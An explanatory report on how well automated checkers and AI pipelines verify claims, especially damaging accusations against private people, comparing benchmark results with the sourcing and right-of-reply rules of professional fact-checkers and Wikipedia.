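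*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a checker that splits each claim into parts and asks two fast commercial models preset questions about them. It consults a third, slower model unless the first two are both confident that the document supports the claim. A fixed rule starts from even odds and adjusts them after each answer, limiting how far any one answer can move the result. Evidence against a claim counts only when two models agree on it.

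GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy of 79.51% was the highest on the public leaderboard in mid-November 2026, but the best single model had 79.45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore. They have released its verdict on every claim, so others can check the score, but they have not released the program. They turned off its web search for this test, so the result shows only how well it checks claims against a document it already has.

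Checkers with similar scores can make very different mistakes. On a sample of 2,992 claims, Hobbs and Hinson compared the full system with each of its three models working alone.

| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| First fast model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Second fast model | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
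| Slower model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The first fast model's balanced accuracy is only 1.3 points below GauntletScore's, but it accepts about a third of unsupported claims, while GauntletScore accepts fewer than a quarter. An editor worried about false accusations would prefer GauntletScore, the slower model, to any of the others, even though its overall score is not the highest.

GauntletScore's catch rate also varied with the type of text. It caught 90.8% of unsupported claims in answers that a model had written from supplied documents, but only 33 of 57 (58%) in summaries of full-length news articles, which was still 12 more than the first fast model caught. Those summaries were mostly accurate with one wrong detail, such as two sides swapped or a writer the article never named. A false sentence about a person in an otherwise correct news summary is the same kind of error.

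On the same test, however, when both fast models were confident that a document supported a claim, they were right on 5,837 of 5,911 claims, or 98.7%. A pipeline that accepted a damaging claim only under that condition would have let through 74 of the test's 6,488 unsupported claims, about 1%, but kept only about a quarter of the supported ones. More than half of the claims come from one dataset, so the exact figures may not hold for news. They do show that a developer willing to lose many true statements can make false acceptances rare.

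### What two rates of 80% mean for 1,000 claims

How useful a verdict is also depends on the share of claims that are false. Suppose a checker checks 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and correctly flags 80% of the false claims and accepts 80% of the true ones.

| | Checker accepts | Checker flags |
|---|---|---|
| 900 true claims | 720 | 180 |
| 100 false claims | 20 | 80 |

The checker flags 260 claims, but only 80 (31%) are false. An editor who checked every flag would find that most of the claims were true and might start to ignore the warnings. Accepted claims look safer, since only 20 of 740 (2.7%) are false.

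Accusations may be false more often than other claims. If 50 of 100 accusations are false, the same checker accepts 40 true ones and 10 false ones, so one in five of the accusations it accepts is false. A developer who tests a checker on ordinary biographical facts and finds that 97% of accepted claims are true cannot assume the same for accusations.

GauntletScore's two rates on the full test are close to 80%, so the example is realistic for reading. If 100 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, GauntletScore would accept about 23 of them and wrongly flag 163 supported ones. The first fast model would accept about 33 and wrongly flag 98. Choosing GauntletScore would stop about 10 more unsupported claims but wrongly flag 65 more supported ones. That tradeoff is poor for trivial details but probably good for statements that someone committed a crime.

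### Do larger models or more models help?

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested three ways of using more computing power to check a claim: a larger model, several passes by the same model, and a procedure with several roles. They used 300 AVeriTeC claims, of which 105 were supported, 105 were refuted, 45 lacked enough evidence and 45 had conflicting evidence. Every method was given the same passages, which contained the annotators' answers mixed with answers written for other claims.

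In the procedure with several roles, which the researchers call a Tribunal, two models quote passages for or against the claim and a program checks that the quotations exist. An auditor model then judges what each quotation establishes without knowing which side it was meant to help. The program gives a verdict only if the auditor's reading agrees with the original proposal.

In the table, a definite verdict is "supported", "refuted" or "conflicting evidence". The 9B and 27B models are Qwen 3.5 models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters.

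| Method | Correct verdicts of 300 | Definite verdicts | Wrong definite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B model, one reading | 186 | 203 | 50 |
| 9B model, majority of five readings | 196 | 212 | 49 |
| Tribunal with the 9B model in every role | 164 | 166 | 36 |
| 27B model, one reading | 156 | 146 | 28 |
| Gemma 4 31B, one reading | 157 | 159 | 38 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B, one reading | 99 | 79 | 22 |

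The small model gave more correct verdicts than all three larger ones, and five readings gave slightly more than one. The order is nearly reversed for wrong definite verdicts, shown in the last column. The 27B model made about half as many of these errors as the 9B model because it more often answered "not enough information". The errors include true claims that a model refuted as well as false claims that it supported, so they are only an approximate guide to false acceptances.

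One claim was that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage described the incident and the sentences but did not name the men. The 9B model accepted the claim and called the missing names a minor gap. The 27B model answered that there was not enough information, because nothing connected the names to the event. The official label was "supported", so the larger model's answer counted as an error.

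The claim was true, but the passage did not name the two men. If a chatbot had put two other men's names in the same sentence, a checker that ignored the missing names would have confirmed a false claim that those men had been convicted. For damaging claims about people, the 27B model's answer is the right one for that passage, and a benchmark that penalises it will steer developers towards the wrong model.

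The set-up may partly explain the larger models' disadvantage. Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt with the 9B model, compressed all the models to fit on one machine and switched off their reasoning mode. A different prompt might have made the larger models decide more often.

The Tribunal did no better than a vote among five readings by one model. It was combined with the 9B model, whose verdict stood unless the Tribunal reached its own. Together they gave 195 correct verdicts, compared with 196 from the vote, and used a similar amount of computing. The Tribunal adds a record of quotations that an editor can inspect, but it also overturned seven verdicts that the 9B model had got right.

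The 27B model and Gemma come from different companies but made many of the same errors. Both were wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of those.

The researchers also removed the annotators' answers and left only passages written for other claims. The 9B model still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B model on 21. Many of these verdicts were correct, perhaps because a passage happened to be relevant or the model had memorized the answer. Others had no basis. For example, the Tribunal marked the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals as "refuted", quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365 that had only the number in common with the claim. The quotation was genuine, so the program's check could not catch the mistake.

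### The claim that answers the question

If a user asks whether Mara Lindt was convicted of theft, the most important claim in the reply is the one that answers yes or no. Claims about her employer and home town matter much less, but a single accuracy figure gives them all equal weight.

Niwa and colleagues had annotators mark whether each claim answered the question directly or added related information. A quarter of the claims were direct answers, and all six models judged these less accurately than the claims that added information. The gap ranged from 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points and was statistically significant for three models. Both groups had nearly the same mix of true, false and unsettled claims, so the mix does not explain the gap.

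Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6%, followed by GPT-5.1 at 74.1%. On direct answers, the claims users had asked about, GPT-5.1 scored 70.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 67.0%, so a developer who compared only the overall scores would choose the model that did worse on those claims.

The four open models also became much more likely to accept claims when the researchers showed them the question and the chatbot's whole answer along with the claim, although the researchers had instructed them to use the answer only to work out what the claim referred to. The share of claims that LLM-jp-4 labelled as supported rose from 54% to 93%, even though the model had the passage that settled each claim. The commercial models changed little when given the same material.

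A verifier checking a claim about a person needs some context to know which Mara Lindt the claim is about. But if it sees the whole answer, a small model may treat a fluent account of her supposed crime as evidence that she committed it. A pipeline can avoid this by giving the verifier only the claim, her job and her town.

### When the label is wrong

A benchmark score also depends on the human labels. Seo and colleagues found that about 16% of the examples in their collection were ambiguous or mislabelled. To find them, they had four models judge all 1,749 examples. When at least one model disagreed with the human label, three further model-based checks examined its reasoning. The 344 examples where the reasoning seemed sound went to human annotators.

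The annotators judged the model wrong in 68 of the 344 examples and the original label wrong in 117. The other 159 had no clear answer. So when a model disagrees with a benchmark and gives a good reason, the benchmark's label may be wrong. The true number of bad labels is probably higher, because the search could not find examples where all four models agreed with a wrong label.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples raised every tested model's score. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4, while MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, rose only from 73.4 to 81.2 and fell from second place to fifth. Some of the improvement was automatic, because no model could reliably get the removed examples right.

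Eleven of the 14 sources in Seo and colleagues' collection are the datasets that make up LLM-AggreFact. The labels on news summaries changed most. In that sample, 47 claims were originally labeled unsupported, and only 21 kept that label after the corrections. GauntletScore's low catch rate on news summaries may therefore partly reflect bad labels, and a lead of a few hundredths of a point on the leaderboard means very little.

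Seo and colleagues excluded examples they judged ambiguous, including some with documents that lack a person's full name. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also removes some of the cases in which a checker could accuse the wrong person.

### The right verdict for a different reason

*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) examined how models reach their verdicts on 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresented a real scientific study that it cited. Expert reviewers had already explained what was wrong with each claim, for example that it drew a general conclusion from a narrow study.

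With the full study and detailed instructions, GPT-5 rejected 74.6% of the false claims, Qwen3-32B rejected 73.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 44.6%. From memory alone, they rejected 84.9%, 82.1% and 76.6%, so all three missed more falsehoods when given the real study. The models may have memorized published corrections of these claims, or a genuine paper on the same subject may have made the claims look credible. An accurate article about a theft could likewise make an accusation against its author look credible, but the experiment did not test this.

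The researchers then broke each explanation into separate lines of reasoning and compared them with the experts'. GPT-5 both rejected the claim and matched at least one part of the experts' reasoning for 32.1% of the claims. Qwen3-32B did so for 15.5% and Opus for 8.3%.

Arguments that differed from the experts' were often still sound. Between 80% and 87% of the models' arguments either matched an expert's or passed a check that they were faithful to the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient to reject it. Opus did best on this measure despite its poor record on verdicts, so when it rejected a claim, its reasoning was usually sound. Language models did much of this grading, and a single researcher checked faithfulness to the study.

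All 84 claims were false, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The experiment measures how many false claims a model catches, but not how many true ones it would reject. It also found that a model's explanation can be worth reading even when it differs from an expert's, though an editor still has to check it, because between 13% and 20% of the arguments failed.

### How often are Google's AI Overviews right?

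In late 2025 and early 2026, Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested a finished product, Google's AI Overviews, at the request of the *New York Times*. Webb (2026) describes the method in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. A program entered questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions, into Google and saved each overview and the text fragments it cited. Oumi used GPT-5 to assess whether each overview answered the question correctly, and its own checker to assess whether the cited text supported each claim.

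Of 1,609 overviews, 91% contained the correct answer. Only 39% were correct and fully supported by their citations, while 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim. Of the 4,876 individual claims, 67% were supported.

"Correct" refers only to the answer to the question. If someone asked where a musician was born, an overview that gave the right town and added an invented criminal conviction would count as correct. The 91% figure is encouraging for people who want a quick fact, but it does not measure whether the rest of the overview is true.

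Oumi also compared overviews from late 2025 and early 2026 on 158 questions, before and after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported by their citations fell from 52% to 38%.

Webb reports that Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three points on a corrected version of the questions. This answers the complaint about errors but not the one about realism. Oumi also compared claims only with the cited fragments, so it could count a claim as unsupported even if the same page supported it elsewhere.

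*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) avoided both problems. It is the source of the 11% figure for unsupported claims that techhelp.ca cited. The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days, obtained 7,583 overviews, and checked the claims against the full text of the cited pages, excluding social media. Most of the unsupported claims did not appear in the cited text. Only 2.7% of all claims contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% had sources that disagreed with one another.

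Two people reviewed a sample of the automatic verdicts and agreed with all 60 in which the checker had found one of these problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the websites cited in the overviews averaged 0.73 for credibility, compared with 0.61 for ordinary results on the same page. But more credible sources did not reliably lead to more faithful claims, which is consistent with the cases of Martin Bernklau and others whom AI systems falsely accused on the basis of accurate articles.

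Half of the searches were about sport, so the 11% is an average over mostly harmless subjects. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined medical overviews using an earlier version of Oumi's checker, which found support for only 47.1% of the statements with direct citations. Across the three studies, none of which measured accusations, the rate of supported claims ranges from 47% to 89%, depending on the questions, the text and the checker.

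### Which falsehoods about people do checkers catch?

Checkers do best with falsehoods that many people have already repeated and corrected. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while AI summaries above the search results did worse. A false story about a president or a film star is likely to have a published correction that a checker can find or that was in its training data.

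Checkers also do fairly well when a short document names everyone clearly and the accusation appears nowhere in it. Hobbs and Hinson describe an AI-drafted message that credited a lawyer with winning an appeal he had only written about. The message went out unchecked, but GauntletScore later flagged the error. The mistake resembles Bernklau's case, in which a writer was mistaken for the subject of his own articles. The GauntletScore result is one example, chosen by the people who sell the checker, but it shows that a program can catch this kind of misattribution.

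Automated checkers do worse on a single false detail in a long, otherwise accurate text, and on claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. A false accusation against a private person can combine both problems. There may be no published correction, and the search may return real articles about a similar crime or a person with the same name.

None of these benchmarks gives a separate score for damaging claims about private people. AVeriTeC consists of claims that fact-checkers considered important enough to investigate, which favours public figures and public controversies. JSFactCheckBench has eleven subject categories, including medicine, nuclear energy and law, but none for people. FActScore uses biographies, but all their subjects have Wikipedia pages, and most of the claims are harmless.

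A suitable test would need true accusations as well as false ones, so that a checker could not succeed by rejecting everything. If a checker catches about 80% of false accusations, measuring that rate to within four percentage points takes nearly 400 of them. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 to have each claim checked, so 400 false accusations and 400 true ones might cost around $6,000, although claims about private people would probably take longer to investigate.

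A public collection of false accusations against real private people would spread those accusations, and future models might learn them in training. This is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Researchers could write about invented people instead, as Metales and colleagues did in their experiments with copied news. That would test how well a checker reads the text it is given. To test searching too, the researchers would have to build a collection of documents, because the web has no pages about invented people. The collection would need to include namesakes, court reports and articles by journalists who covered the trials.

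## How do professional fact-checkers confirm a damaging claim, and can a pipeline do the same?

Professional fact-checkers look for at least two sources, prefer original records to reports about them, and have an editor review the result. Many also contact the people involved. A pipeline can do much of the searching and reading, but it usually can't obtain unpublished information, and it can't be held accountable for its mistakes.

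A fact-checker's ability to question people matters most when a search is inconclusive. If a chatbot accuses Mara Lindt of taking a bribe and no source mentions one, a pipeline can only return "not enough information", but a fact-checker can ask Lindt, her editor and the defendant who supposedly paid her.

### What the codes require

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) assesses fact-checking organisations around the world against 31 criteria, which it lists in *The commitments of the Code of Principles*. For an accusation, the most important ones require a fact-checker to:

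- check all key elements of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists;
- use the best available primary sources, such as a court judgment or a recording, and explain any use of secondary ones, such as a news report about the judgment;
- present the relevant evidence on both sides;
- try, where possible, to contact whoever made the claim and ask for supporting evidence.

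The code allows exceptions to the duty to make contact, because fact-checkers often cannot reach the person who made an online claim and may have safety or other legitimate reasons not to try. They also need not delay their work for a late reply. The duty covers only the person who made the claim, so if a blogger accuses Lindt of theft, a fact-checker could satisfy it by writing to the blogger without contacting Lindt.

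The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) *Code of Standards*, which fact-checking organisations approved in 2022, also calls for at least two sources for the central claim, with the same exception. It adds that someone other than the author must edit every investigation, and that members should offer a right of reply, "when appropriate and possible", to any named person who made the inaccurate claim or who faces significant criticism or allegations, which would include Lindt.

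Two other European rules are relevant to false accusations. Members may use an anonymous source only if naming the source would be unsafe and named sources or material evidence support the information, so three articles that quote "a former colleague" would not be enough. Members must also conceal personal information that could expose someone to harassment, such as a telephone number. Copilot gave out Martin Bernklau's number and address along with the false accusations.

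In *How we work*, the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) requires at least two *independent* sources for the central claim, whereas the matching rules in the two codes specify only a number. Two newspapers that reprint the same agency story might satisfy a careless reading of the codes, but not AFP's rule. Researchers call the use of several independent sources triangulation, and it works best when the sources are of different kinds. A court record and a reporter who sat through the trial are less likely to share a mistake than two newspaper articles.

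AFP's journalists contact any person or organisation that a doubtful claim mentions and ask for their version of events. If a claim attributes a remark to someone, they look for a recording or official transcript and ask the person to confirm the words. If they can't find strong, cross-checked evidence, they don't publish a fact-check.

Membership of a network gives some assurance that an organisation follows such rules. According to *International networks*, a page by the British fact-checker Full Fact, two assessors separately judge each applicant to the European network, and members are reviewed again every two years. These reviews can examine an organisation's procedures, but they can't guarantee that every article follows them.

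### Wikipedia's rules for people who only read

Wikipedia's volunteers write from published material and do not normally interview anyone. That puts them in much the same position as a pipeline, so Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy may be a better model for software than a newsroom's editorial code.

Under the policy, editors must remove contentious material about a living person immediately, without discussion, if it has no source or a poor one. Anyone who wants to restore it must supply the evidence. Even for a public figure, editors should leave out an allegation unless multiple reliable third-party sources document it. If they include it, they should write only that someone made the allegation, and report any denial. For people who are not public figures, editors must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion of a crime unless a court has convicted the person.

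In May 2005 an unregistered Wikipedia user posted a hoax biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler that called him a suspect in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. Nobody corrected it until September. Under Wikipedia's rule on poor sourcing, the first editor to notice such a sentence should delete it without having to prove it false.

The policy conflicts with the professional codes on court records. Fact-checkers value these records as primary sources, but the policy bars editors from using trial transcripts and other court records to support statements about living people. Editors may sometimes use a record to add to what a reliable secondary source has already reported.

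A good argument for this restriction is that a court record may give a name and a charge without showing which Mara Lindt it concerns, and an untrained reader may mistake the charge for a verdict. A journalist can telephone the court to find out, but a volunteer usually can't show that they have done so, and neither can a pipeline. But the restriction also excludes real convictions that no newspaper covered, and it relies on the newspaper having done its own checking. For an accusation, a pipeline could reasonably follow Wikipedia and accept a court record only when a reliable report or a rare personal detail connects it to the right person.

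### What fact-checkers do day to day

Interviews give some idea of how closely daily work follows the codes. Juneja and Mitra (2022) interviewed 26 people from 16 organisations and teams on four continents for *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking*. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents for *Show Me the Work*. Both studies rely on what people said about their own work.

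Among professional fact-checkers, a publisher's in-house checker works most like a pipeline. The checker receives a journalist's draft and source material, verifies the draft line by line, and fixes or removes false claims before publication, partly to protect the publisher from lawsuits. If the journalist relied on an unreliable source, the checker usually finds more sources to bring the total to three or four. One checker told Juneja and Mitra that claims that someone committed a crime come first, because they may require a public records request or a document from a government agency, and both take time.

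Most of Warren and colleagues' interviewees worked for independent organisations that check claims that are already public. They too looked for primary sources, including court documents and the person who first made the claim. A Ukrainian journalist avoided citing news reports because they add interpretation. But Juneja and Mitra found that checkers also treated mainstream news outlets such as CNN as authoritative.

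Fact-checkers' editing often goes beyond what the European code requires. A typical fact-check in Juneja and Mitra's study went through two or three rounds, each with a different copy editor, and the first editor checked whether the evidence supported the conclusion. One Polish organisation in Warren and colleagues' study publishes an article only if everyone on the team agrees. An American journalist recalled repeating the checks on one story about seven times as the draft changed.

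Fact-checkers also choose which claims to check, which makes their results look better than if they had to check everything. One of Juneja and Mitra's interviewees avoided disputes that come down to one person's word against another's, calling them hearsay. Editors turn down claims that few people have seen, because a fact-check could spread them. AFP considers in advance whether it can gather enough evidence to disprove a claim. An accusation against a private person could easily fail all these tests.

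A pipeline checking a finished text cannot decline to check a claim, because it must return a verdict on every one. The closest it can come is to answer "not enough information" and leave the accusation out. Some of the human fact-checkers who spoke to Warren and colleagues had abandoned claims for lack of information, while others preferred to publish what they had found and let readers decide. Publishing an unresolved claim is reasonable for a doubtful statistic, but publishing an unresolved accusation against Lindt would give more people a reason to suspect her.

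### Rule by rule

The table compares professional fact-checkers' rules with what a typical pipeline does. The last column is a judgment about what software could do with current tools, and nobody has tested most of it on accusations.

| Professional rule | What it guards against | What a pipeline usually does | Could software do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent sources | One person's error or lie | Counts or combines passages | Partly; it can group copies but often can't identify a shared unnamed source |
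| Primary sources | Mistakes in retelling | Ranks pages by relevance and often relies on news or Wikipedia | Yes for records online, if it can establish identity |
| Evidence on both sides | A one-sided search | Searches for the claim | Yes, with separate searches for denials, corrections and acquittals |
| Contact with whoever made the claim | Missing evidence or context | Nothing | Partly; it can write to a person, but a chatbot's own invention has no witness behind it |
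| Right of reply | An accusation that its target could easily disprove | At best, looks for a published denial | It can send the question; a person should take responsibility for the exchange |
| Confirmation of quotations | Invented or altered remarks | Looks for a page with similar words | Yes for transcripts and recordings; partly for asking the speaker |
| A second editor | The author's blind spots | Asks another model, if anything | Partly; different models often make the same mistakes |
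| Unpublished records and visits | Gaps in what is online | Nothing | It can request records but cannot visit a place |
| Open corrections | An error that continues to spread | Changes a later answer, sometimes only for a while | It can change the text; an organisation must answer for the change |

The first three rules mainly require better searching and reading, so developers can add them now. The rules about contact, unpublished records and corrections are harder to automate, even though AI agents can send email.

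### Could an agent ask the person?

An agent that offers Lindt a right of reply must first find the correct Mara Lindt. A message to the bookkeeper of the same name would reveal the accusation to a stranger, and one to the newspaper's general address might reveal it to Lindt's employer. The agent should begin with a question that doesn't mention the accusation, such as whether this is the Mara Lindt who reports from the court in Tarnau.

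Then the agent has to judge the answer. A bare denial is weak evidence, because guilty people deny accusations too. Suppose the accusation has a 10% probability of being true, and that 90% of guilty people and 99% of innocent people would deny it. A denial then lowers the probability only to about 9%. A denial with details is far more useful. If Lindt answers that she wrote the article about the theft and that the thief was Paul Ost, the agent can check both statements in a minute. In several of the published cases, one such exchange could have exposed the error.

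If Lindt doesn't reply, the agent has learned very little, and it should never count her silence as confirmation. The message may be in a spam folder, or she may not trust an unknown machine that asks about a crime. A reply may also be forged, and the agent can't detect this from the text alone, so it would need to confirm the sender through a separate channel, such as a telephone number on the newspaper's website.

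Contacting the accused person is also harder at a chatbot's scale. A newsroom contacts someone about one article, but a chatbot may produce the same accusation in thousands of conversations, and emailing the person about each one would be harassment. A company could instead enquire once and store the result for all its systems. It would still have to withhold the accusation while it waited, because a reply may take days and users expect answers in seconds.

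An agent can fill in a records request form, but it can't make an office answer sooner or release a sealed file. Human fact-checkers face the same limits. Juneja and Mitra found that government information in some countries is unavailable, out of date or difficult to obtain.

Some enquiries also depend on people who know a place. In 2024 AFP examined a video that supposedly showed French armoured vehicles in the Ukrainian city of Odesa. Online research suggested it was filmed in Poland, and an election poster in the video narrowed the location to one town. Journalists in AFP's Warsaw bureau then contacted local officials and people involved in the campaign, who supplied a photograph of the exact spot. An agent might have recognised the poster and written to the town hall, but it could not have sent a colleague to look if nobody answered.

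The greatest weakness may be in how replies are handled. The doctor in the Aachen case and the Munich publishers had told Google their side without being asked, and James Keene says he did too. They needed someone with the authority to read their accounts and remove the accusations.

### Corrections that somebody answers for

Professional fact-checkers promise to correct mistakes openly, but their practice falls well short of this. *Beyond compliance* (Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John, 2026) examined the websites of 62 members of the European network. All but one had published a corrections policy. Between January 2024 and mid-October 2025, 42 of the members published 490 corrections in total, and 19 published none.

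The study counted published corrections, not errors, so an organisation with no corrections may have made no serious mistakes or may have hidden them. In a random sample of 299 corrections, about two-thirds did not identify who was responsible for the error, and 37.5% did not explain its cause. Nearly two-thirds did not mention anyone affected, although many of these concerned small updates or typing errors that may have harmed nobody. Only 18.7% changed a verdict or the method behind it.

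About 37% of the corrections appeared within 24 hours, but 26% took a week or more, so a person falsely accused in an article could wait that long even for a professional correction. But the correction then reaches everyone who opens the article later, whereas a chatbot may repeat the accusation to its next user.

Software could help with the clerical part of corrections by logging each accusation, finding the conversations that contained it, blocking it in later answers and notifying the users who saw it. Under the European code, a substantial mistake calls for further steps, including an explanation of how the error came about, which only the company that runs the system can honestly give.

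### AFP's guidelines as instructions for an agent

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested how far professional rules can improve an agent that only searches and reads. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the relevant procedures from AFP's fact-checking stylebook and its description of its methods into instruction files. One file explains how to break up a claim, another how to assess a source, and a third how to judge whether sources are independent and what to do when they conflict. The agent, SkillCheck, chooses the files it needs at each step.

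The researchers compared SkillCheck with DEFAME, the same agent without the instructions. The first test used 491 claims from AVeriTeC and a fixed set of documents. The second used 199 more recent claims and the open web. The researchers allowed only pages older than the claim, to keep the agents from copying a published fact-check. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model | AVeriTeC, without instructions | AVeriTeC, with instructions | Open web, without instructions | Open web, with instructions |
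|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8 | 74.8 | 54.5 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 69.4 | 74.2 | 39.7 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.9 | 76.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 66.9 | 69.1 | 56.4 | 62.9 |

The gains on AVeriTeC ranged from 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points, or roughly 11 to 24 more correct verdicts. The smallest gain, for Qwen, could be due to chance. The gains on the open web were larger, between 5.6 and 7 points, but even in the best result there, more than a third of the verdicts were wrong.

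Most of the improvement came from better searching. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini each gained 3 points when they had the instructions only while gathering evidence. Adding instructions for judging the evidence gained GPT-4o another 1 point and GPT-4o Mini another 1.8. For example, one claim was that President Trump had made vaccines voluntary in the United States. DEFAME searched for the claim in general terms, found an order that encouraged vaccination and a mandate for soldiers, and labeled the evidence conflicting. SkillCheck searched for Trump's statements and for the law, found that such decisions mostly belong to state and local governments, and correctly refuted the claim.

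The form of the instructions also mattered. Giving the agents AFP's original documents raised accuracy by only 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 1.2 for GPT-4o Mini. The documents mix general principles with tasks for human journalists, so pasting a professional code into a prompt unchanged probably won't improve accuracy much.

The instructions raised GPT-4o's cost from about 1 cent per claim to 7 cents, mainly because the model had to process almost nine times as much text. But GPT-4o Mini with the instructions was more accurate than GPT-4o without them, and it cost less than half a cent per claim. Both are old models, and stronger ones may already follow some of these procedures without being instructed to.

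SkillCheck failed to confirm the true claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lived in urban areas because its standard of evidence is stricter than DEFAME's. It had found a 2020 speech in which the country's president gave that figure, and an estimate of 53.5% for 2022, but it required statistical data for 2020 itself. DEFAME accepted the nearby estimates, which is more sensible for a population figure. SkillCheck's approach is safer for an accusation, as it was with the invented remark by Justice Barrett, because evidence that nearly matches an accusation can be about a different person, or about a charge instead of a conviction.

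Chen and colleagues deliberately left out tasks specific to human fact-checkers, and their agent had search tools but no way to contact anyone. Their results support using professional methods for searching and reading, but provide no evidence about interviews or a right of reply. The researchers also don't report how many errors involved accepting a false claim as true, so we don't know how much these methods would protect accused people.

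### How reliable are the humans?

Comparing a pipeline with professionals assumes that people usually get the answer right. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *DeepFact* with PhD-level specialists who had published research in the relevant field. Each specialist proposed questions about the field, AI systems answered them in long reports, and the specialists checked selected sentences from the reports. The researchers had hidden 143 claims with known answers among those sentences, and they paid in full only the specialists who passed this test.

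Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%). Rejecting every claim would have scored higher, at 84%, because the researchers had altered 120 of them to make them false. At least 33 of the specialists' 56 errors must have been on altered claims.

The specialists did much better when reviewing an AI agent's work. In three further rounds, an agent checked the same claims and gave its evidence wherever it disagreed with the current verdict, and the specialists decided which side had the stronger case. Their accuracy rose to 90.9%, or 130 of 143. The auditing method may not explain the whole gain, because the agents became stronger from round to round and a second look at a claim may help by itself.

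In the first of these rounds, the agent was right on 40 claims that the specialists had got wrong, and they accepted its correction on 32. On another 23 claims, the specialists had been right and the agent was wrong. They kept their verdict on 19 of these and adopted the agent's wrong one on four. Both had been wrong on another 16 claims, and none of those verdicts improved.

Those 16 claims are a reason not to send a person only the accusations on which the checkers disagree. If an editor and a verifier both mistake the name in Lindt's byline for the defendant's, they will agree, and the error won't be sent for review. The specialists reached their own verdicts before they saw the agent's, which may have helped them resist its mistakes. An editor who sees "supported" first may look less carefully.

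The comparison with accusations is limited because the claims came from research reports on subjects such as public health and engineering, where a specialist can usually consult published studies. There may be no published studies to consult about a private person's conduct, and then neither a stronger agent nor another round of auditing will settle the claim. The specialists were also subject experts rather than professional fact-checkers, who might have done better or worse.

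Agreement between fact-checking organisations would be another useful measure, but it is hard to assess because they use different rating scales. Juneja and Mitra found scales with four and five levels and no common standard. Two organisations could find the same facts and still rate a claim differently, one as "half true" and the other as "misleading".

### Which claims should go to a person?

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *VEX-Bench* that checking an AI-written misinformation article with an agent cost 3 to 169 times as much as producing it. Some of the articles cited real institutions in ways that left the agent unable to settle the claims without an expert or unpublished data. A pipeline can't send every difficult claim to an editor, because anyone could then overwhelm the newsroom by generating more of them.

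A pipeline should sort claims by the harm they could do before it considers how certain the verdict is. An editor can tolerate a few wrong dates in an otherwise good text, so software can handle most ordinary claims alone. Juneja and Mitra's interviewees already set priorities this way, by asking whether a claim could cause physical harm, mental harm, or loss of social standing.

The table applies this to accusations against Lindt in a text that a news organisation wants to publish.

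| Situation | Who decides |
|---|---|
| A chatbot made the accusation and no source contains it | Software deletes it |
| The only source is an anonymous post | Software withholds it; an editor may investigate if the matter is important |
| One reliable newspaper reports it | An editor looks for a second source and contacts Lindt |
| A court record names a Mara Lindt but does not identify her | An editor asks the court for a date of birth or another distinguishing detail |
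| Lindt denies it, or sources conflict | An editor weighs the evidence and includes her reply |
| A user supplies documents or first-hand testimony | An editor authenticates the documents and speaks to the user |
| A court record and independent reporting agree, her identity is certain, and a search finds no successful appeal | Software could accept it, but an editor should still approve it if she is a private person |

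A public chatbot usually has no editor available, so it should treat the accusation as unconfirmed in the middle five situations. A newspaper can delay a story while it waits for a telephone call. A company that wants its chatbot to publish the same accusations would need to pay for similar checking.

A program that hands a claim over to a person also needs to explain its results. The fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to see which sources a program had checked, how it had searched, which sentences led to its verdict and why it was uncertain. One said that a score of 70% alone would make him "more sceptical, not less", whereas a warning that the data came from a scientist with retracted papers would help.

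For the court record, a useful note to the editor would read: "The judgment names Mara Lindt but gives no age or address. The reporter in our text is 38 and lives in Tarnau. We found no news report of the trial. Ask the court registry for the defendant's date of birth." The editor can then call the registry first and put the accusation to Lindt only if the registry's answer shows that it might concern her.
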